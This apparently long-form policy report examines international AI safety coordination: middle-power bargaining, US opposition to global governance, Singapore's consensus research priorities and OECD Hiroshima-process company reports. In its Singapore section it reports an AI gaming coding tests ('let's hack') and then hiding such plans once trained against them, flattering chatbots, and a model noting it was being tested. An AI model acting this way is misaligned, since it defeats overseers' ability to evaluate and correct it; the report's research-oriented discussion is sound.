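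Japan and South Korea can still attend safety summits, but Pax Silica can limit what they are willing to do there. It deals with goods that governments need now, while a safety agreement mostly offers protection against future harm. A minister who can challenge Washington on only one subject may well choose tariffs or chip licences. Brookings advises middle powers to work inside Pax Silica where interests agree and alongside it where they need their own capacity. It also warns them to expect a reaction, perhaps through conditions on chip exports or pressure on security ties.

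### Bargaining weight also needs a convener

The conveners' best reply is that no middle power can acquire this weight alone. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* describes Judith Dada's proposal, made in the *Economist* after the Fable shutdown, that middle powers combine their advantages to secure access to American frontier models. The Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML, South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, Japan makes semiconductor equipment, and Canada and Norway have energy. Each advantage is fragile alone, but together they might be enough. These governments would need a convener to bring them together, settle who contributes what and keep them from making separate deals.

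Other writers reach a similar conclusion without proposing a confrontation over chips. Liu (2026) recommends trusted partnerships built on complementary strengths rather than an unattainable independence in AI. Chatham House argued in July that unpredictable policy in Washington gives other countries a reason to cooperate, and that they could build on the UN's new dialogue on AI governance. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work, supports work on both capacity and rules. Its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invites proposals on building leverage and on using it to make AI safer. The foundation also sees a role for middle powers as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers. It expects to give out around $10 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model, but research on testing and verification can begin with much less money than a frontier model requires.

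This reply shows that capacity-first plans need meetings too, but not that the meetings would produce safety rules. A coalition that threatened to restrict memory chips could ask for access to models or for limits on dangerous ones, and Washington might grant only one request. Leicht expects national interest to come first, and the governments that lost access in June had good reason to agree with him. Conveners would have to persuade them that safety is part of that interest. They could argue, for example, that an AI-assisted attack would harm a bank or hospital in Seoul whether or not South Korea had access to the best models.

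### Washington's argument against global governance

The Trump administration thinks the aim itself is wrong. At the Paris summit, JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and argued that established companies sometimes ask for safety rules that protect them from smaller competitors. He also said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology firms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit a year later that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, and that centralised control and bureaucracy would hold back the technology's benefits. The United States nonetheless signed the New Delhi text, which was non-binding.

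One serious argument against early agreements is that lawmakers who regulate a fast-changing technology have to guess which features will matter. Wrong guesses are harder to correct in an international agreement than in a national law, because many governments must consent to each change. Leicht, who does worry about the risks, describes the EU's AI Act as a snapshot of the best and worst assumptions of 2023. An international body might also not answer to anyone American voters can remove from office, even though the technology and most of the companies are American.

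The administration's conduct has made its position harder to defend. On 2 June 2026 it issued an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit new models for testing 30 days before release, a period reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying. The order against Anthropic followed ten days later. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly also at the government's request. So companies already face government control over when they release models, and they have trouble predicting it. Conveners can reply that agreed tests and published thresholds would disrupt business less than unexpected government orders. Chatham House argues that the sudden changes confuse markets and weaken cooperation with allies on shared risks.

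The companies' September appeal also complicates the claim about innovation, because several firms that would bear the cost of slower development asked for it. But the companies were not unanimous, and Leicht points out that the risk could stay almost as high if one major developer refused to slow down. To hold everyone to a common pace, the companies would need the government to remove legal barriers to coordination, such as competition law, and to write the agreed limits into law, and middle powers cannot do either for American firms.

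Chatham House also concedes that even minimal global governance is a "non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies. Conveners can avoid a direct clash by keeping their projects technical and voluntary, because joint research or a shared test gives no foreign body control over an American company. But a less binding text, while easier for Washington to sign, is also more exposed to AI Now's criticism.

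### The questions in dispute

The case for convening and the case against it make different predictions on six points.

1. **Do agreed priorities steer research?** If they do, funders and laboratories should have moved money or staff because of an agreed list. Scientists who simply list what they already study would produce much the same document and change nothing.
2. **Do voluntary reports change companies?** Defenders expect a company to improve a practice that it has to describe in public, and customers or regulators to start asking for the description. Critics expect companies to report the favourable parts of what they were doing anyway.
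3. **Does wide membership thin the safety content?** If it does, later texts with many signatories should be vaguer about dangerous capabilities than the Seoul ministers' statement was.
4. **Do hosts follow through at home?** A government needs no foreign consent to regulate its own market or fund its own testers. One that asks other countries for action it has not taken itself gives the sceptics an easy argument.
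5. **Does technical work outlast politics?** Testers in different countries may keep working together while their leaders quarrel. The June directive showed that a single order can also take away the models they need.
6. **Can anything bind without Washington and Beijing?** The EU can set conditions for selling in its market, and other middle powers control parts of the chip supply chain. Both could in principle force a change in how foreign companies develop AI, provided that the governments concerned were willing to bear American or Chinese retaliation for the sake of safety.

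## Singapore's agreed research priorities and their effect on research

The Singapore Consensus is a useful test of the claim that technical agreement can prepare the way for political agreement, because researchers can agree on a list of priorities without changing what they study. Singapore's government brought scientists from rival countries together in 2025 and again in 2026, and both times they produced a list of open problems in technical AI safety. The organisers wanted more money and effort to go into those problems. American and Chinese researchers helped write both lists, but it is much less clear that any funder or laboratory changed its plans because of them.

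### How the 2025 list was written

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 for the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025). Singapore AISI (2025), the national safety institute, announced the finished text on 8 May.

The organisers could work that fast because most of the drafting was done before the conference. A planning committee of eight scientists wrote a consultation draft. Three of them worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at Mila in Montreal and one in Singapore. They combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report with research agendas from other groups, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Britain's safety institute and the US standards agency NIST. They sent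 the draft to everyone at the conference, collected comments in writing and in person, and revised it several times. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's regulator for digital technology and media.

The participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Chinese researchers came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. People also came from the public bodies that test or regulate AI in Britain, Japan, South Korea, France and the European Union. The list of contributors includes an official from New York City's technology office but nobody from a US federal agency, so American expertise came mostly from companies and universities.

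"Consensus" had a limited meaning here. The contributors took part as individuals, and a disclaimer separates their views from those of their employers. Neither OpenAI nor the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the document. The drafters describe rounds of comment but no vote, and they published no list of objections. Where researchers used a term in different ways, the drafters chose a working definition without claiming it was better than the others.

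*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more open about the limits of the agreement, acknowledging that its contributors do not all agree on how to rank the research they recommend. They agreed that each topic deserves study, which is easy to accept when nobody has to give anything up. The Consensus gives little help to a funder with a fixed budget who needs to know which topic should come first.

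### Three areas of research

The 2025 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities follows the safety engineering principle of defence in depth, under which another safeguard should still prevent harm if one fails. It therefore divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after release.

Assessing risks includes finding out what a system can do, how it tends to behave and how it affects the people who use it. One open problem is how outsiders can test a model that its developer wants to keep secret. The developer worries that a tester could steal the model, and the tester worries that a developer who sees the questions will train the model to pass them. The drafters would like both sides to be "blind", so that the tester could not directly read the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and the developer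 could not find out exactly which tests had been run. They thought this was possible in principle, but researchers still had to work out how much access each kind of test needs, and engineers still had to build the infrastructure. A middle power that wants to test an American company's model faces this problem.

The second area, building trustworthy systems, starts with saying exactly what a system should do. This is difficult because a model may follow its instructions, or score well in training, in a way nobody wanted. A chatbot that learns from users' approval may start to flatter them. In one case the drafters cite, a system found weaknesses in the way its programming work was scored. It wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and passed the tests without solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it kept making them but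 learned to hide them, so the fault became harder to detect.

The third area covers systems already in use. Researchers want better ways to notice harmful behaviour, step in when it happens, and trace how AI spreads through society. For example, a hidden watermark can show where an AI-generated image came from, but someone can remove it by altering the image. The drafters compare watermarks to fingerprints, which help the police even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving them. They also want research on how institutions could withstand disruption, but give that subject only a paragraph.

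The three areas cover almost every branch of technical AI safety, so most people in the field could find their own work in the document. This breadth probably made the document easier to agree on. It also supports the sceptics' suspicion that scientists at such meetings mostly list what they already study, especially since the drafters started from the laboratories' own agendas.

### What rivals can share

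The Singapore Consensus argues that some safety research is worth sharing even between competing companies or countries, because it gives its owner little advantage and an accident or a malicious user could harm them all. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety. It suggests that AI rivals have similar "areas of mutual interest" and could share risk thresholds, some tests, records of serious incidents and ways to verify that others keep their commitments.

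Like Teo's airport example, this comparison leaves out the role of law. The Chicago Convention requires governments to hold inquiries into serious aircraft accidents, and no comparable worldwide duty covers AI incidents. A company that reports its own failure may damage its reputation and help its competitors, so a shared interest in the information may not be enough to get companies to report.

Still, some research fits the argument well. The 2026 edition proposes that developers share filters for pretraining data, the text and images from which a model first learns. The filters would remove content such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons. They are easy to share, and no developer benefits from having such content in its data. The contributors cite an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered text related to biological hazards out of a model's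 pretraining data. When the researchers later tried to teach the model the missing capabilities, it was more than ten times as resistant as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. If a Chinese and an American company both used such a filter, both models would be safer without either company helping the other build a better product.

Scalable oversight is a harder case. People already struggle to judge some of advanced models' work, so researchers are looking for ways to let less capable AI systems supervise more capable ones. In one method, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, who should find it easier to spot a mistake once an opponent has pointed it out. A good method could catch a model that was deceiving its users. But developers also improve models by rewarding good answers, so a supervisor that can grade harder work lets them train models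 on harder work.

The 2026 contributors recognise this danger and warn that oversight methods could help developers build capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor. They also caution against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify research that does not make AI safer overall.

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai published a much better method of this kind and a company in California adopted it. Both might catch more bad behaviour, but both might also build stronger models sooner. If they gained equally, neither would lose ground to the other, so the exchange would meet the drafters' standard of little competitive disadvantage, but it could still increase the risk to everyone. The gains might also be unequal, because a company with more computing power could do more with the same method.

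Little harm to each competitor is therefore not enough to justify sharing research. Rivals would also have to ask whether the research makes AI safer on balance, and researchers cannot yet measure that well. The 2025 edition applies something like this stricter test in one place. The drafters thought a country had good reason to warn others that a new system could help criminals, but said that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be too sensitive to share. The 2026 summary is looser, describing research on managing AI's risks as often a mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. That exception covers trade secrets but not a published paper on scalable oversight.

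### The 2026 edition

In January 2026, the government was still assessing whether a second meeting was needed and what would make it useful, Teo (2026) said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*. The meeting took place on 18 and 19 May, again with more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. The main report and a companion report on AI agents followed in July.

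Chinese organisations had a larger role in the second edition. They held five of the 14 seats on the steering committee, up from two of eight the year before. In 2025 the Chinese contributors had come mostly from universities and research institutes. In 2026 employees of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group joined them, alongside staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. IMDA shared the secretariat with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The list of contributors again included no US federal official.

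American and Chinese experts worked together on this document through two rounds of drafting, with a shared staff. But writing a research agenda together is much easier than carrying it out, because writing one doesn't require anyone to reveal a model, pay for an experiment or publish an embarrassing result.

The biggest change in the text is a fourth area, societal resilience, which the contributors added because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. They reported, for example, that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The new section covers how society can monitor the spread of AI, prepare for incidents and recover from them. In it, the contributors recommend research on defensive uses of AI, such as helping to repair vulnerable software faster. They also moved much of the material on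 tracking models and AI-generated content here from the third area.

AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, also receive far more attention. The contributors note that an agent is often more likely to carry out a harmful request than the same model used as a chatbot. They added parts on designing safer agents, on what happens when different people's agents compete or cooperate, and on digital identities that would let others trace an agent's actions. Another new part covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On common benchmarks, these models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Developers cannot recall them after release, and users can remove their safeguards, so one country's decision to allow a release can affect every other country.

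The companion report is more practical. It sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, from design to daily operation. Under "least privilege", for example, an agent should have access only to the files and tools it needs. Under "traceable identity", others should be able to tell which agent took an action. For each principle, the report describes relevant rules or guidance from jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, then gives technical practices from industry. Some principles already have tools that work across companies' systems, but research on groups of interacting agents is much less advanced. A company could start using parts of this report immediately, whereas most of the main report is addressed to researchers and their funders.

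Several subjects lost the separate headings they had in 2025:

- metrology, the science of measurement, as applied to AI risk
- model editing, which makes small, precise changes to a trained model
- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can test whether safety methods find it
- corrigibility, the study of how to ensure that a powerful agent lets authorised people correct it or shut it down

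Some of this work is still covered elsewhere. The part on evaluations discusses whether tests measure what they should, and one of the companion report's principles is that people must be able to interrupt an agent.

The 2026 summary of key updates explains what the contributors added but not what they removed. In 2025 the drafters called better measurement of AI risk an important open area and cited a survey that found too little research on model organisms. A funder who responded with a grant for model organisms could not tell from the 2026 summary whether the gap had closed, the contributors had changed their minds, or they needed the space.

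Measurement is still at least as important as before. The 2026 contributors describe tests of one Claude model by the evaluation company Apollo Research. The model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

### Money and work since 2025

The organisers of the Consensus wanted it to influence research, so its effect on research is a fair way to judge it. According to the 2026 summary, Singapore held the second meeting to encourage public and private investment, so that safety research would keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The Singapore Conference on AI, which organised the first meeting, also hoped the list would lead to international research collaboration.

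In January 2026 Teo announced that Singapore would spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research over five years. According to MDDI's official release, *Singapore invests over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), the money will support new research centres in priority areas, including responsible AI, resource-efficient AI, new AI methods and general-purpose AI.

Teo did not present the plan as a result of the Consensus, though it looks like one. She mentioned the document earlier in the speech, while describing a meeting with Yoshua Bengio in Davos. On fundamental research, she spoke mostly about saving energy and water, a pressing concern in a small country with many data centres, and mentioned responsible AI briefly among the other challenges. She did not say how much money responsible AI would receive, and the term usually covers fairness and privacy as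 well as the dangers in the Consensus.

A smaller grant scheme is closer to the subject but predates the Consensus. AI Singapore's *AI RESEARCH-GOVERNANCE* (2025), a call for proposals from the national AI programme, listed "alignment and safety" as one of its themes. Each project could receive up to S$1.2 million over three years, with up to S$900,000 for technical researchers and S$300,000 for experts in the humanities and social sciences. AI Singapore announced the call on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the scientists met, so the finished Consensus cannot have been the reason for it. At most, the Consensus helped applicants, who could begin submitting proposals two weeks after it came out.

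Officials who promoted the document cited no new funding either. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA staff described it as a research roadmap and a common language that governments could use, including in South-East Asia. They expected it to encourage universities to take up advanced safety research, but named no programme that had begun because of it. The Singapore safety institute's page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also presents a joint test of AI agents with South Korea. The test fits the agenda, but testing AI is both institutes' job, so they could well have run it anyway.

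The second edition reports a great deal of new research in every area but does not credit any of it to the 2025 list, though it would have been a good place to do so. It also states that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace work on safety. Neither edition assigns a topic to a laboratory or sets a budget or deadline.

The Consensus may still have influenced research. A scientist may have cited it in a grant application, a laboratory may have started a project after a conversation in Singapore, or funders in other countries may have used it. Convincing evidence would be a funder's statement that it moved money to a neglected topic because of the list.

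The Consensus's priorities are most clearly continued in Singapore's diplomacy. In September 2026 Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, named evaluation and incident reporting among the subjects on which countries could find common ground (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). Both are among the Consensus's areas of mutual interest. Two days later Singapore proposed a UN treaty on AI safety (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In October the prime minister proposed an international incident-reporting pilot (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). The scientists' work may have given these proposals some support. But Singapore organised the Consensus, so its later policies are weak evidence that the document persuaded anyone else.

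### The missing political questions

The drafters deliberately left out political questions, as The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* noted when the first edition appeared. They excluded research on AI policy and described technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient. Leaving out politics probably helped people from rival countries agree, because researchers from Beijing and California can discuss how to test a model without settling who should be allowed to buy advanced chips or who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

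But some of the technical problems also raise political questions. Both editions discuss tools built into computer chips that could help to verify an international agreement on AI. Engineers can study whether such a tool is accurate and protects trade secrets, but they cannot decide whether a Chinese company should trust an American chip that reports how it is used, or what should happen if the report reveals a violation.

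The 2026 contributors also admit that their group was narrow, since they wrote in English and came from only some parts of the world. They cite estimates that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and 3.7 billion do not use the internet, and most of those people have no part in the discussion. This can affect the research, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. The contributors call for safety tests in many languages, and the IMDA officials likewise want researchers to consider South-East Asia's needs early.

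Their most serious reservation is about the value of more research, because they do not think a lack of scientific progress is necessarily the main obstacle to managing AI's risks. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the danger, but market incentives were too weak to make developers act. This is a problem for Teo's preferred order, in which science leads to testing and then to standards.

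The contributors ended by asking governments to set up reporting systems that get more information from frontier developers, because researchers cannot properly study the risks while companies keep so much of the evidence private.

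## Company reports to the OECD under the Hiroshima process

Governments that want more information from frontier developers already have one public source. Since early 2025, the OECD has published organisations' own descriptions of how they manage AI risks. The scheme began under Japan's presidency of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each reported twice. Because the answers are public and a second round has begun, the scheme is a fair test of whether voluntary practice becomes standards and then law.

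### From Hiroshima to the OECD

Japan hosted the G7's leaders in Hiroshima in May 2023, when governments were still working out how to respond to ChatGPT and similar systems. The leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for Brookings by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports that by December the G7's digital ministers had adopted a set of principles for everyone involved with advanced AI and a more detailed code of conduct for its developers. The code lists 11 voluntary actions, which include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, helping people recognise AI-generated content and contributing to technical standards.

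The code provided no way to check whether companies were following it. Italy took up this problem during its G7 presidency in 2024. In Trento on 15 March, ministers agreed to develop ways of monitoring how companies applied the code, and Italy asked the OECD, on the G7's behalf, to design them. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September with 20 organisations from 10 countries. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), published by the UK government, the participants included start-ups, universities and auditing firms as well as large developers.

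The finished reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that had promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All 13 submitted reports, though Amazon's did not appear until October.

Japan stayed involved after its presidency ended. A Friends Group of 57 countries and one region now supports the process, and 27 international organisations and companies belong to a related Partners' Community. The Friends Group met in Tokyo in March 2026 and adopted an action plan for the year, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by CAIDP, Marc Rotenberg's organisation and a member of the Partners' Community. In February, Japan's communications ministry co-hosted a session in New Delhi with the OECD and Infosys, an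 Indian IT company that had just filed its first report, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*.

The Hiroshima process has continued through three changes of G7 president, whereas the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds lapsed the first time the host changed. This is probably because the G7 gave the reporting scheme to the OECD, which has permanent staff. They kept it running through Canada's presidency in 2025 and had a second version ready for France's in 2026.

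### What an organisation submits

The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks, including through testing
2. managing risks and keeping models and data secure
3. publishing information about what AI systems can and cannot do
4. governance inside the organisation, including how it handles incidents
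5. helping users recognise AI systems and AI-generated content
6. research and investment in safety
7. benefits to society, such as education and work towards the UN's development goals

Nearly all the questions are open-ended. Organisations can write as much or as little as they like, and can describe a single model or the whole company.

To take part, an organisation must be based in a member country of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, or in a place that adheres to the OECD's AI principles. China is in none of these groups, so its developers cannot report from there. Eligible organisations fill in an online form and confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge.

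OECD staff check that a reporting organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They publish the answers in full without verifying them. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff can also ask for further information, some of it confidential, and organisations must submit a new report at least every 12 months. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for reporting inaccurately or for acting against its own report, but somebody other than the staff would probably have to discover the problem.

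Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) pointed out at the launch that a place on that list neither endorses an organisation's practices nor confirms that it complies with the code. Of the five signs of lasting coordination, an outside check on results is the only one the scheme lacks by design.

### Who has reported

Participation has grown, mostly in one jump:

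| Date | Reports published in total |
|---|---|
| End of April 2025 | 19 |
| September 2025, when the OECD's first analysis appeared | 20 |
| End of December 2025 | 25 |
| 2 October 2026 | 56 |
| 30 November 2026 | 60 |

Most of these figures come from the OECD's register, which counts reports rather than organisations. Sixteen organisations have filed twice, so 44 have taken part. Cormann put the number at 25 in February 2026, so it has since grown by about three-quarters, as expected under the case for convening.

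The other nine organisations from the first round had not filed again by the end of November 2026, although more than a year had passed since each had reported. They include Amazon, the Japanese companies SoftBank and Preferred Networks, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs. The rules allow the OECD to delist an organisation for this, but all nine were still in the register. The yearly deadline may have become less strict. When the OECD (2026) announced version 2.0, it merely invited organisations to update their reports annually.

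Pledges to report have also become less reliable. By the end of May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new version. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a report in the register, and Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks were among those that did not. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September. More may arrive soon, because it has set 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for its next full analysis.

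Meta and xAI, two leading American developers, have never filed a report. Neither has France's Mistral AI, which was among those that pledged in May. Canada's Cohere first filed in 2026.

A host government can apparently persuade its own companies to complete the questionnaire. Nine of the 25 organisations in the first round were Japanese and none was French. In 2026, under France's G7 presidency, ten of the 19 newcomers were French, including the Paris transport operator RATP. It is less clear how France or Japan could persuade Meta to take part. Organisations from the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom helped to test the first draft, but the register has no report from any of those countries.

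### One question answered by two developers

The third question in the first section is about how an organisation tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development. One example is red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses.

OpenAI reports in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it uses both human and automated red-teaming. Before it launched GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had access to versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also names the British and American safety institutes and two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, as partners.

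Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which refers readers to the Transparency Hub, a section of the company's website. Most of its other answers do the same. By Bogen and colleagues' count, Anthropic's report is 10 pages long, OpenAI's is 30 and Microsoft's is 60.

These answers alone are no basis for concluding that OpenAI tests more carefully than the other company. OpenAI gives the number of testers and the languages they spoke, but not the number of serious faults they found, how many of those it fixed, or what result would have stopped the release. It explains in an earlier answer that a model with a "High" capability score needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before further development, but readers have to look elsewhere for the scores. OpenAI links to its system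 cards, the documents it publishes with new models, so both companies keep most of the evidence outside the OECD's form.

The answers to the next question can be compared exactly. Organisations have to say whether they use incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to help identify risks, and both developers answered yes. Neither had to say how many reports it had used or what it had changed as a result.

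Another weakness of linked answers is that a company can rewrite them without filing anything. Many of Anthropic's answers link to its *Voluntary Commitments* page. A mid-2026 version of that page describes regular updates to the company's detection methods, "including classifiers" (programs that flag harmful use), while an undated version mentions only the classifiers. The edit is trivial, but a researcher who wants to know what a company promised in April 2025 needs the wording from that month.

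The same page also shows how hard it is to attribute any particular practice to the Hiroshima code. Anthropic lists its certification under an international standard for managing AI as relevant to the code, to the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit, and to two other pledges. It might well have sought the certificate without any of them, since business customers value it.

Yearly reports also go out of date quickly. In 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-4o and o1 as examples, and Anthropic referred to its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The OECD published both companies' second reports on 2 October 2026, almost 18 months after the first. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5, lost the right to offer it abroad and regained that right.

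### What researchers found in the first round

The OECD published its own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. It covers the 20 reports then available. Later OECD pages connect the paper with all 25 first-round reports, but five of those came out after it. Its authors, Perset and Fialho Esposito, found that many organisations combined measurements with expert judgement and used red-teaming to look for weaknesses. Larger technology companies paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Tools that mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks, were less common, and mostly larger firms were trying them out.

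When it announced these results, the OECD (2025) claimed that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The analysis cannot support that claim, because the organisations chose to take part and chose what to say, and nobody had checked their answers. It does show which practices companies want to be associated with. This has some value, because if most developers describe capability thresholds as normal, a developer that has none will find it harder to argue that they are impractical.

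Researchers from the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. In the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, they say companies had several audiences in mind, from governments and business customers to their own staff. Many interviewees thought preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it, because departments had to coordinate, agree on terms and settle who was responsible for what. Some had been unsure whether to describe particular models or the whole company. The researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, and several participants objected strongly. They feared scores would discourage companies from taking part and reward those that wrote their reports to score well.

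They may be right. But a company with poor practices also has a reason to oppose scores, and a careful company gains little from its extra effort without some basis for comparison.

A January 2026 study by Bogen and colleagues drew on the 24 reports published by late November 2025, 110 survey responses, and interviews with people who had designed the reporting scheme, worked for major developers or belonged to civil society groups. Unlike earlier researchers, they sought out people who had not filed a report or barely knew about the scheme. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the scheme but did not know it in detail. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop it had filed a report.

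The main finding was that letting organisations choose how to report makes it easy to take part but also makes the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Some of the companies with the closest public scrutiny and the most staff to answer questions gave the least detail and referred readers to documents they had already published.

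Some of the fault lies in the questions, many of which are only about whether an organisation does something. A company can truthfully answer yes without explaining how well it does it. The signatories of the Paris Call plan to develop standardised findings, which would help if developers agreed to report failures as well as successes.

### Whether reporting changed anything inside companies

For this scheme, the fifth sign of lasting coordination is whether any organisation did something it would not otherwise have done. The OECD, the Tokyo researchers and Bogen's team all report benefits inside the companies that took part. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants found that the exercise clarified roles and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications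 repeats the claim as a reason to value the scheme.

The claim is believable, particularly for smaller organisations. A company that has never decided who deals with an AI incident may notice the gap when it has to describe its procedure in public. Large developers already had safety policies and staff to write them, so they would probably gain less.

The evidence is still weak because it comes only from participants, who volunteered and had reason to think their time was well spent. Researchers who interview only participants also cannot tell whether similar companies made the same improvements without reporting. Bogen and colleagues asked directly whether completing the form had helped bring about internal policy changes ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). But they asked only people whose organisations had filed, and only 24 organisations worldwide had done so.

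The benefits are mostly in coordination. Clearer roles may help a company respond faster when something goes wrong, but they are a much smaller change than a new safeguard or a delayed release. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies explain how their governance has changed over time and whether the scheme caused the changes. The second round offers a chance to examine this, because 16 organisations now have two reports that a researcher could compare line by line. The comparison would not prove what caused a change, but it would show which changes to investigate.

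### Version 2.0

The OECD opened the second version on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It kept the seven themes but changed how organisations report on them. Model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems built by others) can now concentrate on the questions that fit their role (OECD, 2026). Several questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, and new ones cover AI agents. The OECD particularly wanted more small and medium-sized firms to take part.

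This answers several earlier criticisms. In the first round, small service providers had struggled with questions about training data because only their suppliers knew the answers. The tick-boxes also make it possible to count how many organisations gave each answer. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* introduced the first 31 reports in November 2026, and its *Governing agentic AI* added figures on agents on 1 December. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those described specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight assessed the whole system around an agent, including the tools and data it can reach.

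The Singapore scientists had warned that agents carry extra risk, yet most of the reporting organisations that use them do not report examining the whole system. A regulator or an insurer could use this finding.

The percentages mostly describe organisations that never train a frontier model. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied four of the 31 reports, and others came from a Korean preparatory school, a German consultancy and a legal research company. The 20 organisations that have specific practices for agents could include all four of those AI developers or none of them. Readers can check this in the individual reports, which are public.

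The wider membership has shown little sign so far of weakening the scheme's influence on the leading developers, all four of which filed again. That influence was never strong, since it rested on reputation and companies that stayed away, such as Meta, suffered no obvious harm. A larger membership could even increase the pressure on developers if more of the members are their customers. A hospital or bank that has to describe its own risk management has a reason to ask its AI supplier for better information, and can compare suppliers' reports before it buys.

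The greater danger is in how the OECD measures its success. New small firms quickly raise the total number of participants, and each can appear on the same list as OpenAI. Getting a frontier developer to publish its test results would be much harder and would not raise the total. Version 2.0 also left the largest gap open, as the OECD still does not review or verify submissions. The scheme could serve both purposes if the next analysis treated frontier developers separately and named the questions they had avoided.

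### Laws and buyers

The case for convening included a prediction that at least one regulator or large customer would start requiring these reports by December 2026. There is no sign that any has. No known law obliges a company to file, and the OECD warns participants that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework. Some companies told the Tokyo researchers that they use their reports to inform business customers, but this does not show that customers require them.

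Where the reports and the law overlap, the law seems to have come first. Hersey's *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (2025) noted that organisations in the first round emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80% of the questions refer to matters that the EU rules cover, and 58% of those, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire, align with the rules strongly or in part. CeSIA presents this as good news for companies, which can reuse the evidence they prepare for the EU.

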